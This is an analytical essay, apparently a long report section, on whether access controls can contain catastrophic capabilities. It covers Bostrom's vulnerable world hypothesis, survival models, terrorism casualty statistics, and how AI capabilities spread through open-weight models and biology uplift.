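# Can Society Contain Catastrophic Capabilities That Many People Can Obtain?

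## The argument that dangerous capabilities cannot be contained

A catastrophic capability is knowledge, skill or equipment that lets an individual or a small group cause mass deaths or comparable damage. Some writers argue that diffusion, the spread of such capabilities from their first holders to many others, will happen faster than access control can contain it, and that someone will eventually use what has spread. Access control is any rule about who may obtain a good, a service or information, such as a gun licence, a background check on laboratory staff or a company's decision about who may use an AI model. The most developed version of the argument starts from an imagined history of the atomic bomb.

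*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, begins with how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In September 1933, Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which the idea came to him. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom then imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this scenario "easy nukes" and asks what Szilard could have done about it.

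Secrecy is the first safeguard to fail. Szilard realizes that he must keep the discovery secret, but that other physicists will make it too. Few colleagues will stop publishing if he asks without giving a reason, but giving the reason would reveal the idea to the people best able to work it out. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics makes the discovery easier, until any inventive science student can make it.

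Bostrom then supposes that Szilard is very lucky. Szilard persuades Einstein, they get a hearing with President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the excluded physicists speculate about the reason. Some guess right, and a few of them tell colleagues to impress them. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret to show that the ban is futile. Laboratory staff leak it, and spies carry it abroad. Even if no American ever talked, scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently.

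The remaining option is to confiscate the materials, though governments would probably find the will to do so only after nuclear explosions in a few cities. No government could do without metal. Governments could ban glassmaking and seize windowpanes, batteries and magnets, but pieces of glass would remain scattered around for a long time, and some people would have hidden a stock. Bostrom imagines governments enforcing the ban with paid informers, police raids on homes, constant digital monitoring and execution on the spot. Even in this scenario, which is his optimistic one, nihilists, extortionists and people who only want to see what would happen destroy many cities. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put a bomb together from the ruins.

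The story is persuasive largely because of what it stipulates. Secrecy fails because others can rediscover the idea, and the research ban fails partly because it is itself a clue, but confiscation fails only because the ingredients are everywhere, which is not true in the real world. Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and no non-state group believed to have had one, which he credits partly to treaties and nonproliferation (the policy of preventing a capability from reaching more actors). The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb alarmingly simple to make for anyone who had the fissile material. If Taylor was right, the scarcity and guarding of that material have protected cities far more than ignorance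 of the design has. The thought experiment therefore applies to technologies that lack such a bottleneck, but it does not show whether any technology as destructive as a nuclear bomb will lack one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a drawn ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

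Devastation here means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (more than a billion people today) or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thought the loss of a large region of the world would be enough.

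The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States lack the real-time surveillance and interception that would make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
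- **Diverse motivations.** People and states act from a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Besides lone attackers, Bostrom's hypothesis covers technologies that would reward a state for striking first, technologies that would tempt very many people into slightly harmful acts that together would be ruinous, and experiments with hidden, unintended hazards. Only the "easy nukes" vulnerability concerns capabilities that many people can obtain. A world that left the default condition might survive, so the hypothesis does not predict doom, and Bostrom spends much of the paper on the surveillance and global governance that leaving it would require.

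Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He regards that as an open question, but thinks nobody should be at all confident, on the available evidence, that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, and argues that physics alone does not determine where the world lies between them. Whether a given molecule can start a pandemic, for example, depends on how well existing immune systems can respond to it. On this view, society's vulnerability to a dangerous technology can change even if the technology does not, so society could build defences as well as impose prohibitions.

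### Where the worry came from

Nielsen knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's, but many people had discussed the idea earlier. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) contrasted the weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to require large-scale activity, most of it military. Companies were now developing the new technologies for profit, and Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Three years later the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*. According to a review by King (2003), *Worst possible scenarios*, Rees sees the main threat moving from governments to individuals and small groups with access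 to advanced technology. King took Rees to give humankind no better than even odds of lasting another hundred years. The South China Morning Post quoted a milder sentence from the book, which gives those odds to "our present civilisation on Earth". More recently, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists the misuse of biological and cyber weapons by small actors among the main risks of powerful AI.

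Forecasts in this literature have a mixed record. Joy thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, would come within twenty years, and nobody has built one. Rees wagered on a public website that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400. After Covid-19, they deferred settlement because neither could rule out a laboratory leak, as they explain in their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a leak was more likely than not. In a letter that December,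 *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) conceded that winning the bet would not resolve the scientific question. Even a clear win for Rees on those terms would have provided little evidence about deliberate attack, because the wager counted an accident in a professional laboratory the same as an act of terror.

### The argument in four premises

The case for pessimism about access control can be put as follows.

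1. Dangerous capabilities spread faster than institutions restrict them.
2. Among enough holders, some will use them.
3. Access controls leak.
4. For some harms, one success is intolerable.

Therefore access control alone cannot contain such capabilities.

Rees came close to this form of the argument in the note he attached to his wager, which Ridley quotes. He wrote that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He feared "individual weirdos" as well as organised terrorists, and he thought any rules were about as likely to be actively enforced as the drug laws are.

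The first premise compares two speeds. Joy believed it because companies had every incentive to develop and sell the new technologies, and there was no profit in publicising the dangers. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applies the premise to AI, which could speed up science so much that the barriers to new weapons fall before anyone has built the safeguards. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are gaining destructive power at all. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series with such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. His demand for data is fair, but a series of past harms would give little warning of a sudden jump like the one in the thought experiment.

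The second premise rests on the observation that rare motives turn up in large populations. In an interview quoted by his critic Thorstad (2023) in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher Toby Ord feared that the spread of biotechnology would make the pool of capable people "thousands or millions of times larger", and so raise the chance that it includes someone who wants a worldwide catastrophe. Pinker objects, as Rees records in their joint article, that few people want senseless destruction and that only a small fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Ord and Pinker may both be right that the risk depends on both numbers, but they disagree about the fraction, which grows as technology lowers the skill required. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the first.

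Hardly anyone would deny that controls sometimes fail. Rees and Pinker agree that no regulation of biotechnology can be enforced worldwide, "any more than drug or tax laws can be". Bostrom argues that censorship cannot stop independent rediscovery, that limits on materials do nothing where the materials are already in general use, and that the threat of punishment does not deter a person who accepts being caught. How often controls fail matters more, and drug laws are a poor guide to that because they have to restrain millions of willing buyers, while far fewer people want to commit mass murder.

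The fourth premise has the narrowest scope. Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006) reported a lecture from that year in which Rees said that a global village will have its village idiots and that "just one could be too many". His article with Pinker adds the condition that the damage cascades globally, which might happen with a pathogen but would not with a bomb.

A calculation with purely illustrative figures shows how the premises work together. Suppose each holder of a capability independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out a successful attack. With *N* holders, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*, which is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand holders and about 63 per cent for a million. An access control that stops nine attacks in ten would reduce the yearly chance with a million holders to about 9.5 per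 cent, but the chance of at least one success over ten years would still be about 63 per cent. A control can therefore work well by any ordinary standard and still fail the test in the fourth premise, although it delays the first success.

The word "alone" in the conclusion matters for the same reason. A reader can accept all four premises and still favour strict controls, as Bostrom does. He recommends background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, licences to discourage amateur work on dangerous organisms, and DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored providers instead of machines that anybody can buy. He describes these as partial protection against a limited set of threats. He thinks closer screening of laboratory staff could matter most in the first years after a dangerous discovery, when only specialists can use it, and that the time gained could be used to develop more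 lasting defences.

### Why firearms and watchlists are the test cases

States have long used checks and licences of this kind to keep guns from people they judge dangerous. Governments also keep watchlists of named people or organisations considered dangerous, against which officials or companies check applicants and customers. Both measures aim to keep lethal means from a dangerous few while leaving everyone else more or less free to go about their business. Firearms laws mainly regulate an object and its sale, while watchlists identify people, so together they cover the two things a DNA supplier or an AI company must judge about a request, which are what the customer wants and who the customer is. They also have decades of results, which the newer controls do not.

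Firearms fall between Bostrom's two extremes, plutonium and scraps of glass and metal. They are far more common than plutonium, but most have come from factories and shops, where a state can impose checks that it never could on glass and metal. Their record can show how quickly people get around restrictions and how much a rule still prevents when some people evade it. It cannot test the fourth premise, because no one with a gun can kill on the scale Rees had in mind.

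## Repeated mass killing and rare catastrophe as two kinds of threat

A leak in an access control matters more when one attacker can kill more people, and two threat models are commonly used to describe that harm. In a mass-casualty model, attacks recur and each kills from several to thousands of people. In a tail-risk model, most of the expected harm comes from rare, extremely large events, which lie in the "tail", or far end, of a statistical distribution. Because the models differ in harm per event, the same type of weapon can fall under either one. A germ that cannot pass from person to person belongs with bombs and rifles in the mass-casualty model, while a germ that could start a pandemic belongs in the tail-risk model.

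### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom illustrates the difference with two imagined weapons that are equally hard to make. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team spends a year producing a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. Bostrom thinks the nuclear case might not quite amount to a civilisational vulnerability, because most cities would probably escape destruction, although a well-funded terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. In the biological case, he thinks some group would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. He names two groups that would likely have been willing to use such weapons, Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological arms.

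Since the effort is the same in both cases, only the harm per event can explain the different verdicts. Bostrom describes this as an inverse relation, in which a more destructive incident can be harder to cause and still make the world count as vulnerable. The world is vulnerable if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause, or if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause. His "easy nukes" scenario is the second kind, because hundreds of people who had never met could each destroy a city.

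Attacks of limited size can ruin a civilisation if there are enough of them. A nuclear bomb can kill far more people than the thousands usually assumed for a mass-casualty attack, but the damage adds up city by city, so a control that stopped nine bombers in ten would save about nine cities in ten. The same control might in the end save nobody from an agent that kills billions in one release.

### A model of survival with many holders

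Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put the tail-risk case into a formula. Sotos, a physician, wanted to know whether self-destruction could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. His model has two quantities. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The formula has the same form as the earlier calculation with a million holders. If the holders act independently, civilisation survives for *y* years with probability

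C(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Setting C(*y*) to one half and solving for *y* gives a median survival time of ln 0.5 / (*E* ln(1 − *P*)). When *P* is small, ln(1 − *P*) is very close to −*P*, so the median is about 0.7/(*EP*). The median then depends only on the product *EP*, so halving the number of holders helps as much as halving their willingness to act.

If 10,000 holders each have a one in ten million chance of causing ruin each year, *EP* is 0.001 and the median time to ruin is about 700 years. But the chance of ruin reaches 1 per cent after about a seventieth of the median time, or ten years in this example, and 5 per cent after about a thirteenth. Sotos suggests that policymakers plan around these earlier points and compare them with the time needed to develop a defence.

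The formula rests on strong assumptions. It treats attackers as independent, which rules out imitation. If attackers copied one another, attacks would cluster, and a long quiet period would be more likely than the formula implies for the same average number of attacks. Sotos also holds *E* and *P* constant, though he grants that both would change in a real civilisation. When he lets *E* grow by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. Finally, he assumes that the weapon always works and that its first use ends civilisation, so nobody learns from a failed attempt. Defining *P* as the chance of a successful use would allow for failures, but an estimate of *P* would then have to account for skill and luck as well as malice.

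A holder must be able to obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. By that standard, Sotos puts the present value of *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To gauge how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for work on "genetic techniques" published from 2008 to 2015. He found 585,004 publications with 1,555,661 different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. He used these authors to stand in for the people who could exploit some future technique for ending civilisation.

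The 180,000 are people with relevant experience. Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms, and it is disputed whether a technique will ever exist that any of the 180,000 could turn into such a weapon. *P* is even harder to estimate, because it describes the frequency of something nobody has ever done. With *E* at 180,000, a *P* of one in a billion gives a median survival time of about 3,900 years, and a *P* of one in a million gives about four years. Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, but that figure depends on values of *P* that he chose. The formula is more useful for working out what a control would have to achieve.

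### What partial control achieves

Suppose attackers make one attempt a year on average, at random times, and every attempt succeeds unless a control stops it. This corresponds to an *EP* of 1, as in the earlier example with a million holders. The table compares a world where each successful attempt kills 50 people with one where a single success ends civilisation.

| Attempts stopped | Average deaths a year, if each success kills 50 | Median wait, if one success ends civilisation | Chance of a century without a success |
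|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.7 years | Effectively zero |
| 90% | 5 | 7 years | 0.005% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 70 years | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 700 years | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.025 | 1,400 years | 95% |

In the mass-casualty case, a control that stops 90 per cent of attempts saves 45 lives a year, which most governments would consider a great success. In the tail-risk case, the same control extends the median wait for a catastrophe from 0.7 to 7 years and leaves almost no chance of avoiding one for a century. A 95 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long requires a control that lets through only about one attempt in 2,000.

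A leaky control can still help against catastrophe. Stopping 90 per cent of attempts makes the expected wait for a catastrophe ten times longer, whatever the starting point, which allows more time to build the lasting defences that Bostrom had in mind. The control's benefit also depends on how often anyone tries. If attempts came once a century on average instead of once a year, stopping nine in ten would raise the chance of a safe century from 37 per cent to 90 per cent.

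The table favors controls by assuming that they stop skilled and clumsy attackers at the same rate. A control that mainly catches people who would have failed anyway prevents fewer successful attacks than its record of interceptions suggests. It therefore saves fewer lives in the mass-casualty case and delays catastrophe for less time in the tail-risk case.

### How deadly terrorist attacks have been

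Records of past terrorism give some idea of which model fits existing violence. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) analysed a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. These fatal attacks killed an average of 4.35 people, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 7 per cent of all the deaths in the data.

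Such figures come from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but common enough that a few of them can dominate the total. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if human height followed such a distribution, with the average unchanged, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building. They fitted the death tolls with a power law, in which the frequency of attacks that kill *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimated the exponent α at 2.38, which means that raising the minimum death toll tenfold makes attacks about 25 times as rare.

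An exponent of 2 separates the two threat models. Above 2, attacks become rarer faster than their death tolls grow, so each tenfold increase in size adds less to the expected number of deaths. At 2.4, attacks with more than a thousand deaths would account for about 16 per cent of the expected deaths from attacks that kill ten or more. At 2 or below, the largest attacks dominate the expected toll, which is limited only by the size of the population. Terrorism as a whole has therefore been closer to the mass-casualty model, despite its heavy tail.

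The exception is chemical and biological attacks, the category that matters most to the tail-risk argument. Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 1.5 for these attacks when they counted deaths and injuries together, which is well within the tail-risk range. But that exponent is weak evidence, because the category contained only 19 attacks and, as they note, the database overstated the toll of the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo.

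They also found little change over time. The most severe attacks came 6.9 days apart on average between 1977 and 1997 and 5.3 days apart between 1998 and 2006, a difference smaller than the ordinary variation within each period. This somewhat supports Robin Hanson's doubt that small groups have been gaining destructive power, at least up to 2006.

In a later paper, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether the September 11 attack was an outlier. They used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 had killed at least ten people. They removed the New York attack, so the largest remaining event was the truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the largest attacks in each sample, and used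 each curve to calculate the probability of at least one attack the size of September 11 over the 40 years.

Clauset and Woodard used three curves to estimate the chance of an attack on the scale of September 11. A power law with an exponent of 2.4 gave 30 or 35 per cent, depending on whether they fixed in advance where the tail began. Two other curves, with tails that thin out faster, gave 19 and 11 per cent. The data could not show which of the three was right. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the chance had been 11 to 35 per cent, too high to treat September 11 as an outlier.

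For the decade from 2012 to 2021, they forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack as large if terrorists kept up about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. The chance was 4 to 12 per cent at 400 attacks a year and 64 to 94 per cent at 10,000. On this model, measures that reduce the number of ordinary attacks also make an extreme one less likely. The estimates already include the effect of past policing, since the databases record only attacks that went ahead.

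### The limits of extrapolation

The journal printed several comments with the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Mohler (2013) objected that the power law fitted medium-sized attacks better than the very largest ones, which were the ones that mattered. When he let the curve for bombings bend at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a bombing of September 11 size over the period fell from 37 per cent to about 4 per cent, though he had only 43 attacks above the bend. He also pointed out that attacks cluster in time, a kind of dependence that Sotos's formula leaves out.

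Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data with known answers. A 90 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, but in two of their six set-ups the intervals for the chance of a catastrophe did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. In a comment, White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to show how badly past rates can predict rare human acts. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three presidents by 1901. Based on that record, a forecaster in 1902 would have expected about five more during the twentieth century, but there was only one.

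These objections concern attacks of roughly the size already on record. Larger attacks raise a physical difficulty. Mohler calculated that a power law with an exponent of 2.4 gives a 1 per cent chance that the deadliest attack in a sample of this size kills about 37,000 people or more, and he asked whether a knife or a gun could do that. If they cannot, the real curve must fall below the power law somewhere beyond the data. A contagious pathogen could instead push the curve above the power law, because it goes on killing after the attacker has stopped. No attack in the database killed more than 2,749 people, so none of them started a pandemic, and a curve fitted to bombings and shootings gives little guidance about one. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2.3 per cent chance of a chemical or biological attack of September 11 size over the 40 years, which reflects how seldom anyone had used such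 weapons.

The statistics therefore support planning for attacks somewhat worse than any so far. They cannot show whether one person could kill millions, because that depends on biology and on what people can learn to do with it.

### Which threat should guide preparation

AI companies face this choice when they decide which dangerous abilities to test their models for. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that the companies and their advisers have fixated on a single scenario, the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. They take the pandemic danger seriously and praise companies for working on it, but they argue that terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons, explosives and germs that do not spread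 get much less attention, although any of these could kill many people.

The picture they describe is common. A report from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, presents a hypothetical plague, famine or biological attack created by one person with minimal training. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) relayed a report in September that technology firms were scrambling to reduce the threat from AI-driven bioterrorism. A recent roadmap from the research organisation RAND, which Axios described in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), is broader and covers attackers from lone wolves to state-backed groups. Its lead author told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

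Hersman and Nelson's best argument is that making and using a chemical weapon involves different steps from making and using a virus, so testing whether a model can help with a virus shows little about whether it can help with sarin. They want separate tests for each kind of weapon, and say that some companies publish pandemic tests without reporting whether the same models could assist a chemical or explosive attack. The article does not count how many companies test for each kind of weapon, so it is weak evidence of how uneven the testing is, but the technical argument holds regardless.

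Hersman and Nelson also propose partnerships in which government and company staff with security clearances would pool what they know to look for threats. Intelligence agencies hold classified information about who is seeking weapons, and companies see how suspicious users behave, but neither can combine the two alone.

The case for putting pandemics first is older than their article and rests on expected harm. If a chemical attack would kill a thousand people and an engineered pandemic ten million, the pandemic causes more expected deaths unless the chemical attack is over 10,000 times as likely. Bostrom's pair of weapons also illustrates this, because the contagious agent is incomparably worse if both are equally difficult to make. Sotos advises advanced civilisations to focus on defending against self-replicating threats that individuals can possess. He doubts that defences would keep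 up unaided, because a new agent may need a new remedy, and people would have to detect the attack, make perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the agent took hold.

Much then depends on how unlikely the pandemic attack is. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on turning test results into estimates of risk, notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat, especially from lone attackers. Al Mauroni, who writes on policy towards weapons of mass destruction, is skeptical. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a commentary on Hersman and Nelson's article, he asks why an angry loner would attempt a biological weapon when he could buy a rifle and attack a shopping mall. He thinks AI could help with some of the work, but large practical obstacles would remain. He would rather spend money on natural pandemics, which he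 considers much more likely.

Mauroni's question is a good reason to think that most people who want to kill a crowd will keep using guns and bombs. It applies less to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could, because they could not achieve that with a rifle.

Mauroni also summarises an article by the scientist Junaid Nabi, who argues that preparing for natural outbreaks does not prepare a country for deliberate ones. Nabi says American biodefence spends heavily on tracking natural variants and stockpiling medicines, which crowds out work that might catch an attacker, such as monitoring orders for synthetic DNA and unusual purchases of equipment. If he is right, people who agree to put pandemics first still have to choose between preparing for outbreaks and looking for potential attackers.

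The two camps' demands for testing conflict less than their rhetoric suggests, because a company can add a test for help with chemical weapons without dropping the one for viruses. The tests do compete for expert attention, and the two threats need different standards of success. For chemical weapons and explosives, a company can judge a restriction by the deaths it is likely to prevent and accept that some attackers will get round it. For a pandemic agent, it also has to ask how much time the restriction gains and whether anyone is using that time to build defences.

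Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a later biological one, so a company that watches only for the worst case could miss the early signs. Their argument gets some support from the case of Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in Tokyo and had also sought biological and nuclear weapons. Investigators who had taken the group's interest in any one of these three kinds of weapon seriously would have had reason to look for the others.

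## How fast dangerous knowledge and tools spread

Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but never worked out how to release it effectively, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a release that went to plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands. A group can have most of a catastrophic capability and still fail because it lacks the rest. The parts of a capability spread at very different speeds, which complicates the premise that dangerous capabilities spread faster than institutions restrict them.

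Published information spreads fastest. Anyone can easily copy a paper or a manual, and nobody can recall the copies. Software is just as easy to copy, and people can use it without understanding how it works. Hands-on skill spreads more slowly because each new person has to practise, usually near someone who already has it. Materials and equipment vary most in how fast they spread. Every kilogram of enriched uranium has to pass through a specialised plant, while many ordinary chemicals are on sale in any town.

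If an attack needs several components, the scarcest one limits how fast the capability spreads. For nuclear weapons that is fissile material. In biology it may be skill, since laboratory equipment is no use to someone who cannot keep cells alive. The rapid spread of one component therefore puts an attack within many people's reach only if they can already get the others. Cyberattacks come closest to needing software alone, so the premise that many people can obtain catastrophic capabilities should hold best for them.

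### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

AI matters here because it turns some knowledge and skill into software. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best system can do at a given moment, while a fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. A government that wants to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI has a frontier target and can concentrate on the few developers who can afford the largest systems. Stopping terrorists from getting AI help with an attack involves a fixed-capability target, and this becomes harder every year.

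Containment gets harder because once someone has reached a given level of performance, it becomes cheaper for others to reproduce. New chips do more computation for the same money. Researchers find methods that need less computation for the same result, and many of them publish what they find. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, processes the words of a passage all at once instead of one after another, which let developers use the same chips far more efficiently. Latecomers also know that the goal is attainable, and they can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is called distillation.

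A rule that covers only the largest AI training projects can miss models with a dangerous ability, because matching an older model can get cheaper while training the most advanced one gets more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that the first model with the ability costs $100 million to train. Each year after that, the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds and the cost of training the most advanced model triples. After four years, the most advanced model costs about $8 billion, which few companies can pay. A model with the original dangerous ability costs about $1.2 million, which many small firms and some individuals can pay.

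Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

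Some people have told Toner that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. She accepts that this can partly work in some cases. It should work best in cybersecurity, where a better model can find a flaw before attackers do, if the system's owner then installs the fix. It should work less well against a pathogen, because a better model might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine.

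### The lag of open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Nobody can withdraw the model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long a new ability stays under a company's control.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that this lag averaged four months. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests of AI models into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The standard was lenient, as the open-weight model had to score higher in only 5 per cent of repeated calculations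 on resampled test results. When Epoch required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their most capable models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on both kinds of benchmark and concludes that public results understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

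A general score is also a poor guide to any particular danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and also had them attack simulated computer networks without help. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI says the lag in other fields cannot be inferred from these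 results.

AISI's figures also show how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper to use. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker has to pay only this running cost once someone else has trained a model and given it away.

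Later measurements fall in much the same range. By October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an Epoch index of cyber skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared model scores on 3 December and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These numbers come from different tests, so the differences between them do not establish a trend.

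All of these measurements record how long ago a closed model had the score that an open-weight model has now, which is a poor guide to when an open-weight model will match today's best. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI did not predict when open-weight models would match them. British and American government institutes later jointly tested the open-weight Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

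The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter American rules on renting advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation. This is a projection from trade reporting, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for a Chinese model points the other way. Even if the projection is right, the chip controls will have added only a few months to the lag. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention, but consider them far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible.

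### Knowledge and laboratory skill

In biology, AI has already caught up with experts on some written tests and computer-based tasks. Transformer reports that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done at a computer.

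Laboratory work also needs tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist can often see that cells are unhealthy before any measurement confirms it, and can do delicate work without contaminating the samples. A written protocol conveys little of this. Jasper Götting, who helped develop the virology test, suggested to Transformer that some tacit knowledge consists of many scattered facts that people can connect only through years of experience. If he is right, a model can supply that part in words, but people would still have to learn the manual and visual skills through practice.

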